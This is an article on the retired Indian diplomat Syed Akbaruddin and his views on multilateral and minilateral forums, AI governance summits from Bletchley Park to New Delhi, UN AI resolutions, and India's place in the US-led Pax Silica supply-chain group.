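# Syed Akbaruddin on AI diplomacy and India's role in global AI governance

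## Akbaruddin's career and his views on international institutions

Syed Akbaruddin (born 1960) is a retired Indian diplomat who represented India at the United Nations in New York from 2016 to 2020. Since June 2021 he has been dean of the Kautilya School of Public Policy in Hyderabad, and he writes regularly on foreign affairs. He is a negotiator by training rather than a technologist, but his experience matters to AI diplomacy, the bargaining between states over rules for AI and access to it, because much of that bargaining now takes place in institutions where he spent his career.

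International institutions can be multilateral, meaning open to all or most states, like the UN General Assembly, or minilateral, meaning limited to a small group of chosen states, like the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). The UN's work on AI is multilateral. It includes the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) describes as the first truly multilateral agreement to cover digital governance as a whole. The General Assembly has since added a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states, both of which Secretary-General António Guterres presented in New Delhi, according to United Nations in India's *India AI Impact Summit*. Governments also work on AI outside the UN, through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), founded in 2020, and the series of AI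 summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

The size of a forum matters most to the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political group) because small forums leave out most of these countries. India belongs to both small and large forums. Its policy of strategic autonomy is to make its own choices independently of any bloc.

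### Career

Akbaruddin joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1985 and learned Arabic on his first posting, in Cairo. In 1995 he became a first secretary at India's UN mission in New York. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Shri Syed Akbaruddin*, he also sat on the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions during 1997–98. This small committee reviews the UN's spending plans before the General Assembly votes on them, which gives it leverage over any new body that seeks money from the regular budget.

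He then served in Islamabad (1998–2000), in Jeddah (2000–04) and at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna (2006–11). He was the foreign ministry's official spokesman from 2012 to 2015, took over the UN mission in January 2016, and retired in April 2020. New Lines Institute's *Syed Akbaruddin* gives 1 June 2021 as the day he joined the Kautilya School.

In September 2026 a cabinet committee approved him for a second post, a four-year term as a part-time director on the central board of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, according to Times of Oman's *Former diplomat Syed Akbaruddin appointed to RBI central board for 4 year term* (2026). The job is unrelated to foreign policy, but whatever he publishes about Indian diplomacy from now on comes from a government appointee, which was not the case between 2020 and 2026. His statements before he retired in April 2020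 call for more caution. An ambassador speaks for the state, so they are mainly evidence of India's position and only secondarily of his own thinking.

### The atomic energy agency as a model for AI

People who want an international body for AI often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested something like it in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favorably of the idea a month later.

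The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps states use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors measure the material at a site, compare the totals with the government's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the site between visits. The agency cannot punish a state itself, but if the figures do not match and the government will not explain why, its board of 35 states can report the matter to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

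Akbaruddin worked there as an international civil servant, not as India's delegate. He headed the External Relations and Policy Coordination unit and later became special assistant to the Director General. His titles suggest that he dealt with governments and did not do the measuring himself.

The model appeals to developing countries because a state that accepts inspection gets help with the technology. It is a poorer technical fit for AI, because uranium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Proposals for AI inspection therefore tend to focus on advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which are the nearest equivalent to uranium.

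The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. India has always refused to sign the treaty, calling it discriminatory. An AI agency that inspected newcomers but exempted the countries with the strongest models would face the same political objection.

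Staying outside put India at a disadvantage. Between 2005 and 2008, Indian and American officials worked to get India a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that controls nuclear exports. Indrani Bagchi, a former diplomatic editor of the *Times of India*, described the negotiations in a 2023 Brookings podcast with Akbaruddin, *India-China dynamics in multilateral and minilateral organizations*. She said that China's delegates walked out of the Vienna meeting at midnight, and that Beijing agreed only after Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, telephoned President Hu Jintao. Akbaruddin was working in Vienna at the time, on the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency. China has since blocked India's full membership of the group.

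He does not propose the agency as a model for AI in that conversation, in his 2020 interview about global governance, or in the 2017 speech in which he raised AI at the UN.

### Reforming the UN

Akbaruddin raised AI in the General Assembly on 3 October 2017, which was early for the subject. The Assembly was debating the Secretary-General's annual report and his reform plans, which dealt largely with management and included a counter-terrorism office, more women in senior posts and more authority for managers in the field. Akbaruddin welcomed all of these changes but asked whether they were nearly enough. According to the verbatim record, UN General Assembly's *28th plenary meeting* (2017), he described a growing gap between what technology permits and what multilateral cooperation is ready to handle. He asked whether the reforms would prepare the UN for "the furious pace of technological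 advances in artificial intelligence", and for synthetic biology, geoengineering, directed-energy systems and additive manufacturing. He also discussed places that all states need but none controls, including the oceans, cyberspace and outer space, where more than 22,000 man-made objects were circling the Earth.

His questions were rhetorical. He dismissed "minor stabs at modest reform at the margins" and warned that the UN would lose both its relevance and its legitimacy if it waited for a crisis to force change. But AI was one of five items he listed, and he proposed no body or rule for it. The delegates of Jamaica and Kazakhstan also mentioned AI in the debate, both prompted by the Secretary-General's report. The speech shows that Indian diplomats already saw AI as a test of the UN in 2017, but it does not show that they had a plan.

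At the end of April 2020, while still in office in New York, Akbaruddin told India Writes Network, an Indian foreign-affairs site, that COVID-19 had exposed the inadequacies of global governance and that its mechanisms needed "retooling". NDTV's *Syed Akbaruddin*, an index of the broadcaster's coverage of him, lists a news agency report of 4 May in which he made the same point just after retiring. In the April interview he did not say which mechanism had failed or how. Instead, he described how India had worked simultaneously with its South Asian neighbours, the G20 and the Non-Aligned Movement.

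He was more definite about what to do when the UN stalls on terrorism. India has long wanted a comprehensive convention against terrorism, but the General Assembly has never adopted one. He told India Writes Network that the Security Council had closed some of the gaps with its own resolutions, and that "coalitions of the willing" would deal with the problem if UN bodies would not. Terrorism was an issue of life and death, he said, and "we cannot wait indefinitely for everybody to be on board".

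Akbaruddin thus defended small forums conditionally, arguing that states should try the universal body first and bypass it when it is deadlocked and the matter is grave. His two favourite examples of coalitions that work were the International Solar Alliance, which brings France and Australia together with small sunny states, and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure, which helps countries build infrastructure that survives cyclones. He argued that both get past the old quarrel between developed and developing countries by gathering states around a practical need, and that India is well placed to convene such groups because it can talk to every side.

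These are easy cases, though, because both coalitions distribute money and technical skill without asking powerful members to give anything up. A similar coalition could share computing power or training, but it could not limit what the leading AI developers build unless the countries that host those developers joined.

Some time after June 2021, Akbaruddin gave a talk for the discussion forum Manthan on threats that are new to states, have no established global framework, and need more cooperation at a time when competition dominates. Manthan's notice for the talk, *Weaponization of Global Connectivity*, is undated, but it describes him as dean and his first book as newly released. The notice does not mention AI, so the talk cannot count as a statement about it, although AI fits the description well enough.

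Akbaruddin's criticism of international institutions rests on a claim about India's status. In October 2024, NDTV reported, he said that India's wish for equal treatment in a changing world was "just an extension of our independence movement". The UN Security Council most plainly denies India that treatment, since only China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States hold permanent seats and a veto.

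In the Brookings conversation, Akbaruddin explained why the Security Council does not change. In the 1990s, he said, the open opponents of new permanent members were middling powers such as Italy, Argentina and Pakistan. By his last posting, China had taken over that role and was lobbying other governments to say that the time was not ripe and that Africa would lose out. He criticized the United States almost as strongly. American presidents endorse India's claim to a permanent seat when they meet Indian prime ministers, but he said that in more than 30 years he had never heard an American diplomat repeat the endorsement inside the UN, not even "a third secretary" reading from a prepared statement.

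Akbaruddin linked China's new confidence to its financial contributions. When he first served in New York, China paid less than 2% of the UN's budget. By 2023 it paid 15% of the general budget and 18% of the peace and security budget, while India's share had risen from about 0.6 or 0.7% to a little over 1%. He argued that a country that pays that much starts to behave like an owner. The same reasoning puts India in an awkward position, because it wants a permanent Security Council seat but pays about a fifteenth of what China does.

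### Large forums and small ones

The case of Masood Azhar, leader of the Pakistan-based armed group Jaish-e-Mohammed, shows how much power a seat on the UN Security Council gives a country. India wanted the UN to add Azhar to a sanctions list that obliges every state to freeze a person's assets and bar them from travel. A committee of all 15 Security Council members decides on listings by consensus, so a single objection can block one, and China, Pakistan's ally, kept objecting. Akbaruddin recalled Chinese diplomats asking why India and Pakistan did not settle it between themselves first. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, once claimed never to have heard of Azhar. India tried four times over 15 years, by Akbaruddin's count.

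The deadlock ended in 2019. In February, Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed a bombing that killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, and the United States, Britain and France put Azhar's name forward. China blocked it again in March. The United States then circulated a draft resolution to the full Council, where China would have had to defend its objection publicly, and on 1 May China withdrew its objection. India, which was not on the Council that year and had no vote, won because three permanent members took up its case. Akbaruddin, who ran the campaign in New York, called the cost of such victories huge.

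India does better when every state votes. Akbaruddin's book *India vs UK* covers an example, the November 2017 election for the last open seat on the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. A judge needs an absolute majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, which vote separately, and no country can veto a candidate. India's candidate, Dalveer Bhandari, kept winning the Assembly while Britain's, Christopher Greenwood, kept winning the Council, so neither was elected. Britain, well behind in the Assembly, finally withdrew Greenwood, and Bhandari took the seat.

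Akbaruddin thinks the secret ballot in such elections matters a good deal. He told Brookings that governments that give in to pressure in public may vote differently when nobody can trace their vote, and he offered this as a reason why only one international organisation still had a Chinese head in 2023. Bagchi had said earlier in the same conversation that China led some of the UN's biggest bodies, so the two were evidently counting differently.

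Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN in 2017 and 2018, repeatedly asked Akbaruddin for an informal meeting of the Quad ambassadors, and each time New Delhi told him to refuse. The official reason was that the Quad should be handled in capitals and should not spread into the UN. Akbaruddin pointed out that this was inconsistent, because Indian diplomats in New York were already meeting as part of BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). He says that the Quad countries held no meeting at any international body until 2020, and that India has "definitely moved on" since his time in New York.

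Akbaruddin judges a forum by whether its members help write the rules and can settle disputes somewhere neutral, as well as by its size. Who started it matters less to him. Madan, the podcast's host, asked why India had joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Chinese initiative, but stayed out of the Belt and Road, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. Akbaruddin answered that the bank is based on a treaty negotiated by its members, including India, and that its lending rules are modelled on the World Bank's. India is its second-largest contributor. In the Belt and Road, China decides what to fund and sets the budget each year, and disputes go to Chinese courts. He called this "a hub and spoke arrangement".

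Membership alone does not give a country influence. Akbaruddin explained that China and Russia deal with each other on the Security Council every day and can trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. India has little to offer because it is involved in fewer subjects. It also assigns different officials to different groups and misses the connections between them. He gave the example of digital policy in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body where China and Russia have the most influence. India can be alone there in resisting the view that data should be under the sole control of the state concerned. Tanvi Madan noted that India was once closer to Russia and China on such questions, but had since moved towards giving companies and civil society a say in governing the internet.

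Akbaruddin said Chinese diplomats spent years placing President Xi Jinping's phrases in UN resolutions. "Win-win" and "community of shared destiny" sounded harmless, and most delegations let them pass. India noticed sooner because it already objected to the Belt and Road on sovereignty grounds, while by his account the Americans took two or three years to see the problem. Resolutions usually come up again each year with last year's text as the starting point, so a phrase that gets in tends to stay until someone works to remove it.

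He looked for allies among the middle powers, naming France, Germany, Italy and Britain, though he apologized for applying the label to Britain. He no longer expected Russia to shield India in the Council as it had during the Cold War, because any challenge there would now come from China, Russia's partner. He also thought Indian diplomats were too defensive about human rights, given how strong the country's laws are on paper.

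Akbaruddin dismissed the idea that China plans in centuries. Its diplomats make mistakes like anyone else's, he said, and the Belt and Road changed its name within a few years of its launch. Their real advantage is that Beijing sends them back to the same countries and lets them specialise. India cannot match China's money, so in his view it has to be quicker on procedure, which means spending more on its negotiators.

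## 2023 and 2024: the first international rules for AI

Governments had agreed on general principles for AI before 2023, at the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) in 2019 and at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, presidents and prime ministers took up AI, and by the end of 2024 governments had produced two sets of summit declarations, two General Assembly resolutions and a UN compact. Searches turned up no column, talk or interview on AI by Akbaruddin from 2023 or 2024, so his arguments about other subjects are the main guide to how he might have judged these agreements. His conversation with Brookings about China's conduct in international bodies came out on 13 December 2023, while GPAI's members were meeting in New Delhi.

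### Bletchley Park, New Delhi and Seoul

Ministers from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023. The signatories included the United States, China, India and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic" harm, and they agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration did not require governments to pass laws or companies to change their products. The summit's most durable result was a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024.

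On the second day, ten governments and the European Union agreed with the leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. China and India were not among these governments. António Guterres also spoke that day and offered the UN as an "inclusive, equitable and universal platform for coordination on AI governance", according to Northeast Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards* (2023). He had appointed an advisory body on AI a week earlier.

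GPAI worked more like a standing organisation than the summits did. Its experts ran joint projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and its ministers met once a year. India was a founding member in 2020, and Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted it as one of only four members from the Global South. China did not belong. At the New Delhi summit of 12–14 December 2023, the 29 members agreed on a declaration about balancing progress in AI against misinformation, unemployment, unfairness and threats to personal data and intellectual property. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, pointed out that this was just a declaration and reported that experts hoped India would write its own standards, as the European Union was doing.

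The Delhi list is closer to what worried Indians at the time than to the catastrophes that ministers had discussed at Bletchley Park six weeks earlier. A fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna had spread widely in November, and Gateway House, a Mumbai think tank, warned of what such videos might do in the coming parliamentary elections. The government answered that existing laws were enough. It is hard to tell how Akbaruddin would weigh catastrophic risk against everyday harm or unequal access. In his 2017 speech he grouped AI with synthetic biology and directed-energy systems, which suggests that he was thinking more about danger than access, but a single list is weak evidence.

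The second AI summit took place in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. The ten governments of the Bletchley testing group signed the leaders' declaration with the European Union, and a wider group of 27 countries, including India, signed a ministers' statement. China took part but did not sign. Companies made more specific promises. Sixteen AI developers, including one from China and none from India, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company would set its own threshold, and no government could penalise it for breaking the promise.

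In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI. The combined group had 44 member countries, most of them already in the OECD. India remained a member but had not helped write the group's founding principles, although it had endorsed a version of them through the G20 in 2019. These principles are also voluntary, but parts of the OECD's work have since been adopted in binding law. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, defines an "AI system" in words very close to the OECD's.

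### The UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact

The United States proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which all 193 members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China. Lokmat Times (2024) reported that India's ambassador, Ruchira Kamboj, wrote that she was "Happy to co-sponsor the Resolution on AI". This was the Indian government's position. Akbaruddin had left the same post four years earlier.

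In the resolution, states called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and support for developing countries, and urged one another not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution does not cover military AI. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is a recommendation, and it did not create a body or open treaty negotiations.

China proposed the second resolution, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again by consensus, this time with the United States backing China's text. States promised to cooperate more on training and infrastructure but did not specify any amounts of money. They also endorsed a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This language resembles China's complaints about American limits on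 chip exports, which the United States kept in place after the resolution.

India wants much of what the July resolution calls for, but it has reason to be wary when China is the sponsor. In the Brookings conversation, Akbaruddin said that India and China had mostly cooperated in their early years together at the UN, giving development issues as his first example. Tanvi Madan reminded him that he had once called the two countries "frenemies". She said that by 2023, Indian officials were working to keep praise of Chinese development initiatives out of BRICS joint statements.

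The Global Digital Compact went further by committing states to set up a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. States also asked the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding for developing countries. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden, Chola Milambo and Anna Karin Eneström, led the negotiations, which they discussed at an event recorded in Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation*. Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Irish Times (2024) noted that most of the Compact's aims concerned access to digital technology, but that on AI it dealt with risks as well as benefits. The Compact is not a treaty, and it gives no one the power to inspect an AI developer or stop it from releasing a model.

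Russia tried to amend the Pact just before its adoption. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia could have used its veto in the Security Council, but no state has a veto in the General Assembly. Akbaruddin had learned much the same about the two bodies from the 2017 election to the International Court of Justice.

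### What inclusion means in practice

Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister, and James Manyika, a Google executive, chaired the Secretary-General's advisory body. Its researchers counted which countries had joined each of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the Bletchley declaration. Artigas and Manyika reported in *Unlocking AI's potential for all* that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South.

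The first number is less significant than it seems because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is stronger evidence of exclusion, since it means that three-fifths of the world's states had no part even in the larger groups. India had joined the G20 and GPAI and signed at both Bletchley Park and Seoul, so it argues for the excluded countries as a participant itself.

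The advisory body had 39 members from every continent, and governments took up several of its proposals in the Compact. Its rapporteurs, writing in Philstar (2024), called their own project the first "genuinely global effort" to govern AI on everyone's behalf, but UNESCO's members had already adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

Countries with no large AI company still have reason to want a say in AI rules. According to the US-based Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), many states have had to live with unequal international arrangements that were painful to correct, and they want to avoid depending on AI technology and rules they had no hand in making. The spread of the OECD's definition of AI into European law shows how this can happen. A software company in Nairobi or Hyderabad that sells to Europe has to work with a definition that few developing countries helped to draft.

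Countries also need money and staff to make use of a seat. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) welcomed the requirement for geographic and gender balance in the UN's new AI bodies, but warned that holding meetings in Geneva and New York would create travel costs and visa problems for some participants. A ministry with two people working on technology cannot follow the OECD, the summits and the UN at the same time.

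Computing power is even less evenly spread than seats. According to a 2025 opening statement to ECOSOC, the UN's Economic and Social Council, 80% of the world's computing infrastructure is in North America, Europe and China. In March 2024 India's cabinet approved about 1.25 billion dollars for a national AI programme, including more than 10,000 of the specialised processors that train and run AI models. That January, the American company Meta had said it would own 350,000 of one leading type by the end of the year. India chose to pay for its own processors, but few countries in the Global South could afford to do so, and neither the General Assembly nor the Compact provided any.

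The same statement described a field test in Benin, where clinicians used a portable ultrasound device with built-in AI to diagnose tuberculosis without a laboratory. The device had a sensitivity of 93%, meaning it detected 93 of every 100 patients who had the disease. Sensitivity does not measure how many healthy people the device would wrongly send for treatment. To find that out, a health ministry needs people who can test the device on local patients. South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) referred to this kind of skill when it argued that access to AI without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, wants those countries to have their own institutions to test, evaluate and verify AI systems.

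The agreements of 2024 gave developing countries more voice than resources. Every state could join a future dialogue, and the Compact set up a UN working group on data governance, but funding was to be voluntary. The coalitions Akbaruddin favours, on solar power and disaster-resistant infrastructure, put resources first, and an AI version could start without the agreement of all 193 states.

### Large or small forums for AI

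Supporters of small forums say that they move faster than the UN, and on AI this was partly true. The summits did move quickly. Britain announced its summit in June 2023 and held it five months later, and the company promises followed six months after that. But the General Assembly was also quick for a body of 193 governments, adopting its first AI resolution less than five months after the Bletchley Park summit. The UN took longer to build institutions. States agreed in September 2024 to hold a global dialogue on AI, which first met in July 2026.

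The declarations from Bletchley Park, New Delhi and Seoul were no more binding than the UN's texts, although small forums are also supposed to produce stronger commitments. CFR judges the effects of the summits' pledges "uneven and unclear at best". But the summits did include the companies that build the most capable models, and those companies made promises about specific decisions, such as when not to release a model. The UN's general principles apply to all states alike. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) treats such generalized principles as a key feature of multilateral work on AI, but they require little of a government with no leading AI developer on its territory.

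The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, did write a treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. India had no part in the negotiations. Indrani Bagchi's examples in the Brookings conversation show that states do not always obey binding texts. In 2014 India accepted an arbitration award that gave Bangladesh most of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal, but two years later China ignored an award in favour of the Philippines over the South China Sea. Madan replied that states find it very hard to reverse something already done, so preventing it matters more. This applies to AI too, because nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

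In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the UN must lead. Chatham House is more doubtful because it sees the UN's AI bodies as deliberately cautious, with little power beyond setting an agenda. Akbaruddin's approach to terrorism falls between these views. He favours trying the UN first, then forming a coalition if it stalls on a grave danger. No record was found of him applying this approach to AI, but it would support trying the UN first on access and training, where it had just reached consensus twice. A smaller group would be easier to justify for catastrophic risks, but it would need both the United States and China, and China did not sign at Seoul.

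The Carnegie Endowment saw multilateral frameworks as a way for India to develop a position and work with other countries, though it was unsure how a UN body would operate across so many legal systems. *India's opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in India's World, describes a debate split between "elite safety concerns" and "sovereign control", and sees an opening for India to shape the rules. By the end of 2024 India had a place in nearly every large discussion of AI but was still missing from some of the technical ones. The international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched that November to develop common ways of testing models, included Kenya but not India among its founding members.

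## 2025 and 2026: the Paris and New Delhi summits and great-power rivalry

Akbaruddin wrote directly about AI at the end of 2025, when the United States left India out of a new group of countries that supply the AI industry. His two known pieces on the subject are an NDTV column of 15 December 2025 and an essay for the February 2026 issue of the magazine India's World. Both treat AI as a source of national power. None of the columns NDTV lists under his name from July 2025 to March 2026 is about the AI summits or the UN's new AI bodies, so his views on those can at most be inferred from his writing on supply chains and strategic autonomy.

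### The Paris summit and the two powers' plans

India and France co-chaired the third AI summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the opening address and called for a collective effort to establish governance and standards (Embassy of India, Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He also announced that India would host the next summit (PMO India, *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, 2025).

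The leaders' statement favoured open, inclusive and sustainable AI and wider access to it. The Statesman's *AI Diplomacy* (2025) puts the number of supporting countries at 61, while Abhijay A's *India's role in shaping inclusive AI governance* (2025) puts it at 57. India and China both signed, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more about national security and more practical detail on governance. According to *India's Way Ahead on AI*, in India's World, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, wanted governments to build AI and its infrastructure instead of "hand-wringing about safety".

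That July, both powers announced plans to spread AI abroad. The Trump administration said it would export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. Either plan could give a developing country technology it lacks, but the country would then rely on the United States or China to supply it.

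Akbaruddin criticized both governments in the following months, over trade and security rather than AI. On 14 October, after Beijing tightened its controls on mineral exports, he wrote that China had "reminded the world why diversification is destiny". On 8 December he warned that the latest US National Security Strategy could reduce India to a "convenience partner", one that Washington would call on when useful and otherwise ignore.

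### Akbaruddin on Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and chips to energy and shipping. The United States launched it in December 2025 without India. The eight initial partners were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia.

Some Indian commentators took this as a snub and others thought it unimportant. Akbaruddin disagreed with both in NDTV's *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*. He argued that each partner controlled a "chokepoint", a stage of the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands, for example, makes specialised chipmaking machines, and Australia has critical minerals. Once one club controls enough chokepoints, he wrote, trade starts to depend on membership. In a crisis, members get supplies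 first, and outsiders face delays, paperwork and higher costs under rules they did not write. He expected the new technological order to develop in the same sequence: "small groups first, chokepoints next, and market access later".

He thought India had something to offer because it is home to nearly 20% of the world's chip design engineers. It had also approved ten semiconductor projects in six states, including plants for testing chips and for packaging them (enclosing finished chips and connecting them to other hardware). For the next two to three years, he recommended that India give priority to processing and recycling critical minerals, for which the government had set aside 1,500 crore (15 billion) rupees, and to expanding chip packaging, which it could do without trying to match the most advanced factories. He called capability "the priority" and membership "the consequence" of it.

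The Minerals Security Partnership, another American-led group, gave him a precedent for joining late, since India entered it a year after it started in June 2022. But joining late is hard to reconcile with his own warning, because a late member accepts rules that earlier members have already written. In 2023 he had preferred the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to China's Belt and Road partly because India had helped negotiate the bank's treaty.

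The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bengaluru, took a calmer view three days later and linked to his column as an "alternative perspective". Its *Pax Silica Minus India* (2025) called India indispensable to any global chip strategy, inside the group or not, and suggested that Washington might be using the exclusion as a temporary bargaining tactic in trade talks. Both sides thought highly of India's chip designers but disagreed about whether talent gives a country influence if it is outside the group.

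*Writing Global Rules for the Age of AI*, which appears online in India's World without a byline, makes a broader case. The essay is very probably Akbaruddin's, because *From the Editor* in India's World names him as a contributor who "warns that power ultimately belongs to those who write the rules". It describes AI as a stack of three layers. Minerals, chips, data centres and electricity are at the bottom, with talent, data and capital above them. The top layer is the spread of AI through government and industry, along with the rules and standards that shape it. The essay argues that a country cannot just buy AI once, because it continues to depend on every layer.

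Akbaruddin's emphasis had changed since his 2017 speech to the General Assembly. He did not mention the UN in the Pax Silica column. He had earlier treated small coalitions as a fallback, but now expected them to act first. This was more a prediction than an endorsement, since he also warned that supply-chain coalitions "can become tools of power". The rules he had in mind also determine who can buy chips and minerals, and on what terms. He did not discuss whether anyone should test AI models or limit dangerous ones.

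Recent US policy supported his point about access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped India's purchases of advanced AI chips while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect, and India had no vote on either decision.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South. The organisers built it around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects such as skills, science, safety and access to computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the summits' agenda broadened steadily between Bletchley Park, where existential risks dominated, and New Delhi, which addressed AI's practical effects.

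More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, giving it wider support than the Paris statement. They agreed that AI should be secure, trustworthy and available to many countries instead of a few. But the declaration is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, as the Indian magazine Civil Society pointed out. Because it required so little, the United States could endorse it even though American officials said at the summit that their country "rejects global governance of AI".

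In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, saw the summit as the end point of a deliberate turn from safety and regulation towards innovation. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in Deccan Herald, was harsher, arguing that India had talked about inclusion while courting investors and promoting the adoption of AI "and nothing more". Company promises support the criticism. Developers had promised in Seoul to hold back models they judged too risky, whereas in New Delhi they promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili would help many users, but it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

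Safety was still on the programme. A co-chair of one working group told the Carnegie Endowment that its members debated mechanisms and wording but never the substance of their output. This may mean that governments agree about safety more than their speeches suggest, or that the group avoided anything a government would resist. The second edition of Bengio's international report on AI safety also came out shortly before the summit.

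The shift suited countries whose main problem is lack of access. South Centre welcomed the summit as proof that these countries' needs could be central to the AI agenda. Its *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) recommended linking the summit's results to the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. Without such a link, a new host can drop the previous host's priorities, because the summits have no permanent staff and change hosts every time. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027.

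In his NDTV columns, Akbaruddin did not answer the criticism about safety. His argument that supply chains determine who benefits from AI is a reason to care about access, but not to care less about safety.

### India between the United States and China

India joined Pax Silica at its own AI summit, about two months after Akbaruddin's column. Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, had announced in January that Washington would invite India as a full member. He said the two countries should work together on new technologies "from the very start", rather than bringing India in after the systems were settled, according to StratNews Global's *Trade Frictions Set Aside As US Invites India To Join Pax Silica*.

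India signed sooner than Akbaruddin had advised. It could not have built much new capacity for minerals or packaging in two months, so either Washington already valued what India had or politics mattered more than capability. Takshashila's guess about a bargaining tactic now looks more plausible, because the two governments announced a trade deal on 2 February, between the invitation and the signing. The timing alone does not prove that one led to the other.

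Akbaruddin was right to describe Pax Silica from the start as a group covering the whole AI supply chain. Much of the Indian press treated it as a semiconductor group, but the Carnegie Endowment found that the group's declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once.

He discussed the trade deal on 4 February in NDTV's *Two Peculiar Reasons Behind The Timing Of India-US Trade Deal*. The United States would cut its tariffs on Indian goods to 18% and remove a separate 25% penalty for buying Russian oil. He thought the larger gains would come from access to technology, investment and a better place in supply chains. He named semiconductors and critical minerals among the areas for cooperation, but did not mention AI anywhere in the piece. President Trump had announced the deal on social media before anyone published its terms, and Akbaruddin warned that "what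 proclamations give, proclamations can take away". He argued that India needed written rules and that its exporters should use the pause to find other markets.

By 9 March he was more worried. War had broken out around Iran, and the United States had just relaxed its restrictions on India's purchases of Russian oil. In NDTV's *Iran-Israel War And The Limits Of India's 'Strategic Autonomy'*, he accepted that this brought relief but argued that if Washington could publicly tighten and loosen India's energy choices, autonomy was less a settled doctrine than "a claim tested by circumstance". In his view, a country loses autonomy when its freedom to act depends on someone else's approval, even if nobody has asked it to choose a side.

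In 2020 he had praised India's ability to talk to every side, and he still thought its ties with Washington, Israel, Tehran and the Gulf states gave it an advantage. But he now wanted operational preparation to support the diplomacy. This column does not mention AI either, and he has not said anywhere on NDTV whether India's dependence on American chips resembles its dependence on imported oil.

India's membership of Pax Silica complicates its claim to speak for developing countries. In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (2026), Karthik Nachiappan of the National University of Singapore describes how India promotes access for the Global South while deepening its own supply-chain partnerships. Most developing countries remain outside Pax Silica, exposed to the disadvantages that Akbaruddin listed when India was outside too. Akbaruddin argued in his column that capability would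 let India join on terms that strengthen its autonomy. That argument explains what India gains, but it does not explain how Kenya or Bangladesh would benefit, unless India uses its membership to argue for them or shares what it obtains.

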